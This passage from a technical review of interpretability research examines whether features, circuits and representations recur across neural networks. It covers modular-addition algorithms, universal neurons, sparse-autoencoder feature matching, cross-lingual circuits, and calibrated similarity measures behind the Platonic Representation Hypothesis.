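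The Clock would require the neurons to receive cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* can't produce. The theorem assumes that neurons receive such a sum, which already excludes the Clock, so the case against the Clock depends on measurements showing that real neurons fit this assumption.

The team downloaded the models that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, and examined the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In both models, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the same disc. Both models also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza.

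The team then trained 703 networks of each of four types: transformers with fixed attention, transformers with standard attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that receive them side by side. For every neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. The distributions of these pairs differed by only 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer on a standard statistical measure, but by at least 0.17 between either kind and the side-by-side MLPs. Those MLPs formed a torus. A disc is a linear projection of a torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all four types follow one scheme.

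Their own appendices show that the transformers are not identical. Even the 0.03 difference was statistically significant. The gap was much larger, at 0.78, on the original test of how similarly the two inputs affect the output, although neither of the two original tests always distinguished them. Some first-layer neurons in the standard transformers also had a term that depended on *a* and *b* jointly, as the Clock requires. The team describes attention as a weak nonlinearity that does a little of the combining before the MLP layer does most of it. The difference between Clock and Pizza therefore appears to be one of degree in the networks they examined.

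### Where the disagreement stands

The networks in this comparison were trained on 90 per cent of the possible pairs, whereas the original modular-addition network was trained on 30 per cent. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) examined the original network in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*. They varied its inputs continuously around each circle and measured how the MLP layer's contribution to the output changed. Under ideal rotation, a small circle of inputs would give a small circle of outputs. Although the network answers every pair correctly, it typically gave an ellipse between 1.9 and 2.6 times as long as it was wide, depending on the frequency, and for some inputs the shape was also mirrored.

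An ideal Pizza would produce an ellipse exactly twice as long as it is wide, because it doubles the midpoint's angle without changing its distance from the centre. The measurements are therefore compatible with a Pizza-like step inside the network that provided the evidence for the Clock, but they do not establish one, because other kinds of distortion could give similar ratios. Fuentes and colleagues also used artificial inputs, and found that the amount of distortion had almost no relation to how confidently the network answered real inputs.

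Other recent work supports the general trigonometric account in new settings. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained by ordinary gradient descent with networks trained by another learning rule, DFC. To recover 95 per cent of their accuracy, the networks needed 6.7 frequencies on average under gradient descent and 9.3 under DFC. In every seed under both rules, the cosine formula fitted only to the training pairs gave the correct answer for all the unseen pairs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model trained to add numbers shown as images also grokked and used periodic features. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) reports that training a single neuron without weight decay does not necessarily leave it with a single frequency.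 The assumption that each neuron has one frequency therefore depends on the training set-up.

Modular multiplication shows that two algorithms can seem different because of how we describe them. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained to multiply used all frequencies about equally, unlike networks trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing multiplication with frequencies suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number except zero is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 4, we can write them as 3² and 3⁴ and add the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, the network uses only a few frequencies and multiplies by adding angles. This description fits both tasks without leaving out any detail of the circuit.

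Researchers have reached some agreement, partly through better evidence and partly by describing the networks more coarsely. The guarantees for permutation networks and the new measurements of the Clock and Pizza models provided better evidence, which changed what researchers believe about particular neurons. The approximate Chinese Remainder account and the claim that a disc and a torus belong to one scheme rely more on a coarser description. Researchers still disagree about whether the remaining differences between Clock and Pizza amount to different algorithms. For permutation networks, McCracken and colleagues think the coset results refute the account based on group representations, whereas Wu and colleagues think that account was partly right. Networks without clean circular embeddings remain less well understood.

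Strong universality still fails under all of these accounts. Two networks that differ only in their seed can use different frequencies or group representations, and nobody can yet predict which ones a given run will learn. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises the more basic question of why training produces Fourier features at all, since gradient descent does not have to find them just because they solve the task.

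## Do the same features and circuits recur in large models and across tasks?

Researchers can describe nearly every neuron in a small network that does modular addition, but nobody can do this for a large model. To compare two large models, researchers have to find parts they can identify in both, and they started with a few neurons in vision networks.

### Two features in vision networks

Olah and colleagues based their universality claim on two kinds of neuron, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. They found both in four image classifiers with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also saw such features in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and did not know whether these low-level features were the exception or the rule.

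High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to fine detail next to a smooth area, such as at the edge of a sharp object in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in an early layer of InceptionV1. Similar neurons appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, each time 29 to 33 per cent of the way through the network. A version of AlexNet trained on scenes also has some candidate detectors.

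Both high-low frequency detectors and the circuit that builds them recur across models. In InceptionV1, most of the neurons that feed these detectors fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. The fine-texture group excites a detector on the side where it looks for fine detail and inhibits it on the other side, while the coarse-texture group does the reverse. Detectors for different orientations use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements. Breaking down the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 also revealed a fine and a coarse component.

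This partly meets the standard Olah and colleagues had set for a universal circuit. But it concerns only one early feature in convolutional networks, and the researchers judged the match mainly by looking at generated images and plots of the weights.

### A parallel in mice

Experiments in mice now partly support the suggestion that brains also contain high-low frequency detectors. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response. They used this network to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but were all predicted to activate it strongly. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average about 75 per cent as strongly as to their single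 best image, compared with a predicted 85 per cent.

For many neurons, the part of the scene they responded to was divided in two. These neurons needed a fixed pattern in one area but responded to any piece of a particular texture in the other. About 77 per cent of neurons preferred finer detail in the texture area than in the fixed area. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

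The parallel is more convincing because the team was not looking for it. They wanted to know which changes to an image a neuron tolerates, and the difference in detail emerged from the results. It is still only a parallel, because tolerance to shifts on one side is central to the description of the mouse neurons but not of the artificial ones. The figure of 99 per cent of neurons preferring images with a boundary comes from running the predictive model on artificial images. That model is itself a convolutional network, so the figure is weaker evidence about brains than the recordings are. The researchers also say that the results need testing in other species, including monkeys.

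### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made the first large comparison of this kind in language models. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron in each other copy with the most closely correlated activations.

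With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search with artificial units, made by randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and subtracted the resulting correlations from the original ones. If a neuron's best matches had an average correlation of 0.8 and its best artificial matches averaged 0.2, its excess correlation would be 0.6. The researchers counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no threshold is correct in principle.

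In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1 per cent. The figure was 4.16 per cent for GPT-2 small and 1.26 per cent for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The researchers chose models with the same architecture and data because universality was most likely there, so they would expect less agreement between models that differ more.

Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter, one to a comma in the previous token, and another to medical text. One makes the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050, the range where most years fall. Universal neurons also tend to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons with a single meaning. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training and mostly remain universal. Setting their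 outputs to zero changed the models' predictions, while doing the same to all the other neurons had little effect.

The low percentages do not show that the models learned different features. Because the test subtracts the score for mixed neurons, it counts a match only when both models represent the same feature with a single neuron. If two models had a feature for French text but spread it over different combinations of neurons, the test would find no match.

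### Matching features instead of neurons

Sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into a long list of candidate features, let researchers look for matching features in different models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from two models by how closely their activations correlated on the same text, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions in one model, their partners should too, even if the second model's whole feature space is rotated relative to the first's. In the middle layers of several pairs of models, including two sizes of Pythia and two generations of Gemma, the arrangements were much more alike than those of randomly paired features.

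These scores cover only the features that were matched well. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to spaces or punctuation, which raised the scores significantly, and pairs whose strongest tokens had no keyword in common. This filtering is reasonable because a feature with no counterpart would otherwise be paired arbitrarily, but a high score therefore doesn't measure how much of either model is shared. The result also depends on which model's features are matched to the other's, as *Towards Universality* (2024) notes in a comparison of Pythia with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. Every feature in Pythia could have a close match in Mamba even if many of Mamba's features had none in Pythia.

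Low scores are also hard to interpret, because retraining an autoencoder with a new seed changes many of its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two models with identical features could therefore seem to share less than a third of them.

Some researchers avoid the problem by training one dictionary of features for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature number 500, for example, has to work for all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variance in the models' activations as four separate dictionaries did. Each model's encoder selected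 128 features for a piece of text, and on average 59 of these were the same across the four models.

The dictionary's training produces some of this agreement, because it makes all four models use the same active features at any moment and lowers the loss when one model's features can be used to reconstruct another's activations. As a better test, Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three of the models and then fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The original three determined which features were active, and only the strength of each feature came from the new model. The reconstruction was still 94 to 96 per cent as good as that of a dictionary made for the new model alone, so the features active in three models are also a good guide to what is active in a fourth.

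A feature description that was accurate for one model also tended to be accurate for the others, although only 17 to 30 per cent of features, depending on the labelling method, had a clear description in any model. The models differed more in how they used a shared feature. Scores that measure a feature's relation to the input and its effect on the output had correlations of only about 0.5 between models.

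*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of four models into a common space and trains one sparse autoencoder on the result, without indicating which model each activation came from. For the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features. The overlap was just as large for pairs that included OLMo, which the autoencoder had not been trained on. The fitted translation may account for some of this agreement.

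Joint training can also hide similarities. Researchers use crosscoders, which are joint dictionaries, mainly to find differences between models. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a common way of keeping crosscoder features sparse can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

### Circuits across tasks and model sizes

Merullo and colleagues (2023), cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found that language models reuse some components of one task's circuit in another's. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, mention similar findings across models. One is that successor heads, attention heads that turn an item into the next in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", recur in several model families. In another, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia models of different sizes have consistent circuits for indirect object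 identification, the task of naming who receives something in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Sun and Toneva's test also matched Pythia models to one another, but mostly not to GPT-2.

Two tasks can share components without sharing a circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one task works on another. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the model gives the right answer as large an advantage with only the circuit intact as it normally does, and 0 if the circuit contributes nothing.

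In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, the task of recalling which object is in which box. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Neither circuit could replace the other, even though they shared many connections.

### Circuits across languages

Multilingual models offer a more natural comparison, because the same grammatical task comes up in many languages. In the present tense, Spanish verbs change with their subject (*hablo*, *hablas*, *habla*), Swedish verbs don't (*talar*), and most English verbs add *-s* only in the third person singular. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) studies subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families.

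They gave each model two prompts that differed only in the pronoun, such as "I" and "she". While the model processed the "I" prompt, they replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the "she" prompt, and measured how far the prediction moved from "speak" towards "speaks". They repeated this for every head to map which ones mattered, then compared the maps for different languages within the same model.

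The maps for languages with verb endings were much more similar to one another than to the maps for languages without them. English was in between, but it was more similar to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. When the same attention head was important for two languages, it divided its attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in nearly the same way for both. The study covers attention heads but not MLP layers, and its prompts asked for conjugations directly instead of using ordinary sentences.

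Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for shared directions instead of shared heads. They searched for a single direction in the model's activations that carries the number of the subject. The phrase "The man near the cabinet" should continue with "is", but if they replace only the value along this direction with the value from "The men near the cabinet", the model should predict "are". They then applied the direction found in English to sentences in other languages.

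Across 15 languages, four models and three grammatical constructions, the directions worked much better in other languages than in control tests, such as applying a verb-agreement direction to pronoun gender. They worked better the more similar the two languages' syntax was. The team found no clear effect of model size, though they had expected smaller models to share more between languages because they have less room.

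Both studies examine the internals of one model at a time. They show that a network reuses its own parts when two languages pose the same problem. This supports universality across tasks, but it doesn't show that a second model would solve the problem with the same circuit. A broader pattern did recur across the five model families, with the most sharing between languages that mark agreement on the verb.

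### Different circuits for one task

If circuits transfer between languages, they might also transfer between versions of a single task in English. Rai and colleagues tested this by making 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. For example, one variant of indirect object identification has three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then checked whether each circuit worked on other variants. The simplest task, sequence completion, requires the model to continue a repeated sequence, as induction heads do.

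| Task | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs worked in both directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The overlap in connections was 0.60 to 0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions and 0.41 between those for the first and eighth.

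The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Success in one direction could mean that one circuit contains the other or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. The researchers counted any loss of faithfulness greater than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be slight.

The overlap figures are weaker evidence against universality than they seem, because even the circuits that failed to transfer in either direction were mostly made of the same connections. Overlap here is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Its median was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. If each circuit has 100 connections, an overlap of 0.45 means that they share 62. Two circuits chosen at random would share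 about five, since each circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's connections. The last two medians are almost equal, so the amount of overlap is a poor predictor of whether a circuit will transfer fully.

### How circuit discovery can mislead

By contrast, Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked different but did the same thing. In their copying task, a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they ran the extraction three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control.

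The circuits for rare tokens were larger, and each frequency band had connections of its own. These differences don't necessarily mean that the models handle rare and common tokens differently, since even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits. Connections found for one band also helped with the others, and activations from one band could stand in for those from another. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance.

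The likely cause is redundancy. Suppose either of two connections is enough to carry information to the output. A common discovery method removes connections one by one and keeps only those whose removal does damage. It removes whichever of the two it tests first, because the other is enough, and then has to keep the other. Testing them in a different order therefore produces a different circuit for the same computation, and small changes in the input can affect which circuit the method finds.

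Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests correctly distinguished the two rules.

The two studies' results agree where they overlap. Sequence completion is much like the copying task, and it is the only task for which all of Rai and colleagues' circuits worked both ways. They estimated noise by resampling the test prompts without repeating circuit discovery, so instability in discovery might explain some of their smaller failures on other tasks, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.93 to 0.27.

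Discovery methods can also make different mechanisms look the same. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit using an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts, and got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The method had combined two partly separate circuits, although the result would count as one mechanism for both tasks by the usual standard. Of its connections, 15 per cent appeared only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 28 per cent in both.

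Test results also depend on which parts of the model are left intact. An attention head may send its output to dozens of later components, only one of which belongs to the circuit, but many researchers keep all of the head's outgoing connections when they test the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Almost any circuit can then seem to work on almost any variant, because so much of the model is still in place.

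### What, where and how in code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two models that different companies trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Programming languages suit this kind of comparison because their grammar provides a fixed list of concepts, such as loops and import statements. The study covers 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust.

For each concept, Wilam wrote many prompts that used it in different ways and identified the neurons active in all of them. Some of these neurons might respond only to the word "for" and not to a for loop, so Wilam removed any that were also active when the keyword appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The proportion of neurons left measures how much of the model's activity is specific to the concept.

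Concepts with more dedicated neurons in one model tended to have more in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust (1 would mean identical rankings). In both models, the proportion of dedicated neurons was two to three times as large for Rust concepts as for Python ones. But there were clear differences. In Python, Qwen had a much higher proportion for simple keywords such as "import" and "break" than for control structures such as loops (0.31 against 0.09), while in DeepSeek the two proportions were almost equal.

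Concept-specific activity peaked in different layers in the two models, around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both programming languages. The high-low frequency detectors, by contrast, had appeared at almost the same relative depth in every network. Activity also built up differently from layer to layer. For simple Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12. Anyone reusing a finding about a particular layer would therefore have to locate it again in the new model.

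Wilam compared only two models, so we can't tell whether the data, the architecture or the random seed caused these differences. The activation threshold may also have contributed. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its activation exceeded 0.5 in absolute value, and used the same threshold in every layer of both models. Almost all neurons in Qwen's late layers passed it. If activations are larger in some layers of one model than in the other, the apparent locations could shift. The "circuits" in this study are sets of neurons without the connections between them, so the same concepts could matter in both models but be computed differently.

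### Strong or weak universality

The comparison of GPT-2 models trained from different seeds is the most direct test of strong universality, and individual neurons failed it. The question remains open for features because the choice of autoencoder can create or hide matches. None of these studies compares complete circuits, including their features and connections, between language models that differ only in seed. The differences between GPT-2 and Pythia, and between the two code models, are less direct evidence against strong universality because those models also differ in their training.

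The results fit weak universality better, but so would almost any mixture of similarities and differences. The most informative evidence comes from specific expectations that could have failed but didn't. High-low frequency detectors in three other networks used similar components, and the features active in three language models were of some use for describing a fourth. But one early vision feature and a dictionary for a few language models of similar size are a narrow basis for a claim about all models and tasks.

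## Do whole representations converge as models grow?

To match features between large models, researchers first have to find the features, and the results depend on the tool they use. Comparing entire layers avoids this step. Researchers give two models the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one model's layer are also close together in the other's. The models can have different widths, and one can even take photographs while the other takes captions of them. If layers become more alike in this sense as models grow, a zoomed-out form of universality holds, even if the models' features and circuits differ.

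### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two tables of similarities. Take *n* inputs, and subtract from each neuron's activations their average over those inputs. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the dot product of the first layer's activations for inputs *i* and *j*, and *L*ᵢⱼ the same for the second layer. Then

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs, including each input paired with itself. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

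Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. They trained ten networks with the same architecture from different starting weights, then looked for each layer's most similar layer in the other networks. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, against 45.4 per cent for linear regression. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change its CKA with another layer, so the measure doesn't depend on which neuron stores what.

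Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the set of the *k* inputs closest to it in one model and *B*ᵢ the corresponding set in the other. The score is the average fraction they share:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

If a photograph and its caption share three of their ten nearest neighbours, they contribute 0.3 to the score. The distances themselves don't matter. Stretching long distances more than short ones can lower CKA, but it doesn't change which neighbours are nearest.

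### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares photographs and sentences to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners there see of real objects.

Huh and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker models were. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave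 open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They had also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbours partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

Representations may converge as models grow for several reasons. A representation that works for many tasks has to meet more constraints, so there are fewer candidates. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best candidate, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

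Their most precise argument concerns structure that different kinds of data share. Imagine a world made of separate events, each of which has exactly one picture and one sentence. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, the dot product between its activations for observations *a* and *b* becomes

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant

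Suppose two events each make up 1 per cent of all events, and 0.1 per cent of nearby pairs consist of these two. The pair is then 10 times as common as chance would predict (0.001/0.0001), and the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. Each event has one picture and one sentence, so the figure is the same for both. A vision model and a language model would therefore end up with the same table of similarities, apart from a constant. In a test with real data, the layout of colours derived from how they occur together in images was roughly the same as the layout derived from language models.

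This resembles the explanation of why month names form a loop, which also starts from how often words occur together. But real captions leave out much of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover such cases, and found that more detailed captions gave better alignment. The observed trend could also have more ordinary explanations, such as overlap between the models' internet data or researchers' habit of building similar models.

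*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic reading. The idealised argument for that reading ends with a probability distribution over events. The essay objects that neural representations can't converge to this distribution because it isn't itself a representation. The objection is to how the Platonic hypothesis describes the endpoint of convergence, so the measured similarity could still be real.

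### How width creates similarity from nothing

Suppose two layers have *d* neurons each, and all their activations on *n* inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their CKA is not zero, even though the layers have nothing in common.

An input's dot product with itself is a sum of *d* squares, so it is about *d*. Its dot product with a different input is a sum of *d* products that average zero, and the square of that sum is *d* on average. In the top line of the CKA formula, the *n* self-pairs contribute about *d*² each, while the other pairs cancel out on average. Each sum under the square root contains the same *nd*² from self-pairs, plus about *n*²*d* from the roughly *n*² other pairs. For large *n*, where subtracting the averages makes little difference, this gives

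CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

All of this similarity comes from the fact that every input resembles itself in both layers. Neighbour overlap leaves out self-pairs, and its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width. With 1,000 inputs and *k* = 10, the chance levels are:

| Neurons in each layer | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
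| 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Someone who compared wider and wider models on the same 1,000 inputs could therefore see CKA rise steadily even if the models shared nothing.

Real layers are less extreme, because their activations vary mostly along a few directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average CKA when the inputs are randomly re-paired. This average depends on each layer's effective number of dimensions, (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*², where the *λ* are the variances along the layer's principal directions. If both layers have 4,096 neurons but only 50 effective dimensions, the chance level with 1,024 inputs is 50/1,023, or about 0.05, instead of the 0.8 that random activations would give.

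Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and depth adds to the problem. Researchers usually don't know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 noisy scores will tend to exceed the highest of 50.

### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

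Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves each model's activations unchanged. They then recompute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, just as in the original analysis. Repeating this hundreds of times gives a threshold that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

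(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. They conclude that most of the apparent global convergence came from width and depth. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises close pairs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

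The team therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because models with identical distances would also have identical neighbours. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis still holds after the correction, because it was also based on neighbours, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Huh and colleagues drew.

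Shi and colleagues reopen the question of global convergence. When the maximum score across layers is calibrated, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if other layers match better. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model has a best score of 0.40, but another of its layers has many effective dimensions and raises the threshold to 0.35. The calibrated score falls to 0.08, although the best match improved. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When the researchers used the original preprocessing and calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction. Calibration is still necessary, but the loss of the CKA trend doesn't establish that global convergence is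 absent.

### Which inputs are related and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so comparing the two measures changes both properties at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these properties with a global measure that ignores distances. The measure uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models share.

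After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally increased with model size. The team then reduced the weight of any shared neighbour or link whose length differed between the models, after putting the lengths on a common scale. The penalty grows as a parameter *τ* shrinks:

| *τ* | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
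|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

With the stricter penalty, the increase in scores with model size flattened at both scales. This is more informative than the drop in the scores themselves, which a stricter penalty is bound to cause. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

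The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half of the tree. In the vision and language models they studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures local similarity, which fits the correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues found between their tree and neighbour scores. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

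### Neighbours in a larger collection

Local agreement may be coarser than it sounds. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, and in a collection that small, an input's nearest neighbour can be barely related to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so enlarging the collection does not by itself eliminate agreement.

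With more candidates, each model's nearest neighbours are closer matches, but in different ways. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers kept *k* at 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Shi and colleagues agree that the fall in overlap comes at least partly from testing shorter distances, so the result limits how detailed the agreement can be but doesn't contradict the original measurement.

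More informative captions improved agreement between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words, in a test with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement stayed well below that between two vision models, especially on a measure that ranks all the distances. The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, and the recent ones did not follow the earlier trend when ability was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to text prediction. This test varied only the language models, so improving the vision models as well might give a different result.

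### Similar layers and similar circuits

Even a perfect match between two layers would not show that the models contain the same circuit. A layer's activations show how a model arranges its inputs at one point, but not how earlier layers produced that arrangement or how later layers use it. The two tiny networks that detect whether their inputs differ have identical input and output layers, which would score 1 on CKA, but they use different algorithms in between. Llama arranges the months in the same circle as simple word-vector models do, but it does not use that circle to add.

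Two networks can also use the same algorithm but score zero on measures of similarity. Suppose two networks add modulo 7 by rotation around a circle, one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 2. In the first, the nearest neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2, and in the second they are 4 and 5. The two networks have no nearest neighbours in common for any number, so the neighbour overlap with *k* = 2 is zero. The CKA between the two circles is also zero. Relabelling the numbers would turn one network into the other, but both measures compare the networks with the labels fixed.

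Less drastic changes can lower CKA without affecting a network's outputs. For example, rescaling one direction in a layer changes the distances between its representations, but the later weights can compensate. Shi and colleagues study this in a linear network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The conservation law for linear networks fixes part of the scaling at its starting value, so two runs from independent random starts almost surely end with a CKA below 1, however much data they have. Weight decay removes this freedom to rescale, so all the best solutions for one dataset have the same distances. Whether two layers match can therefore depend on a training setting unrelated to the task.

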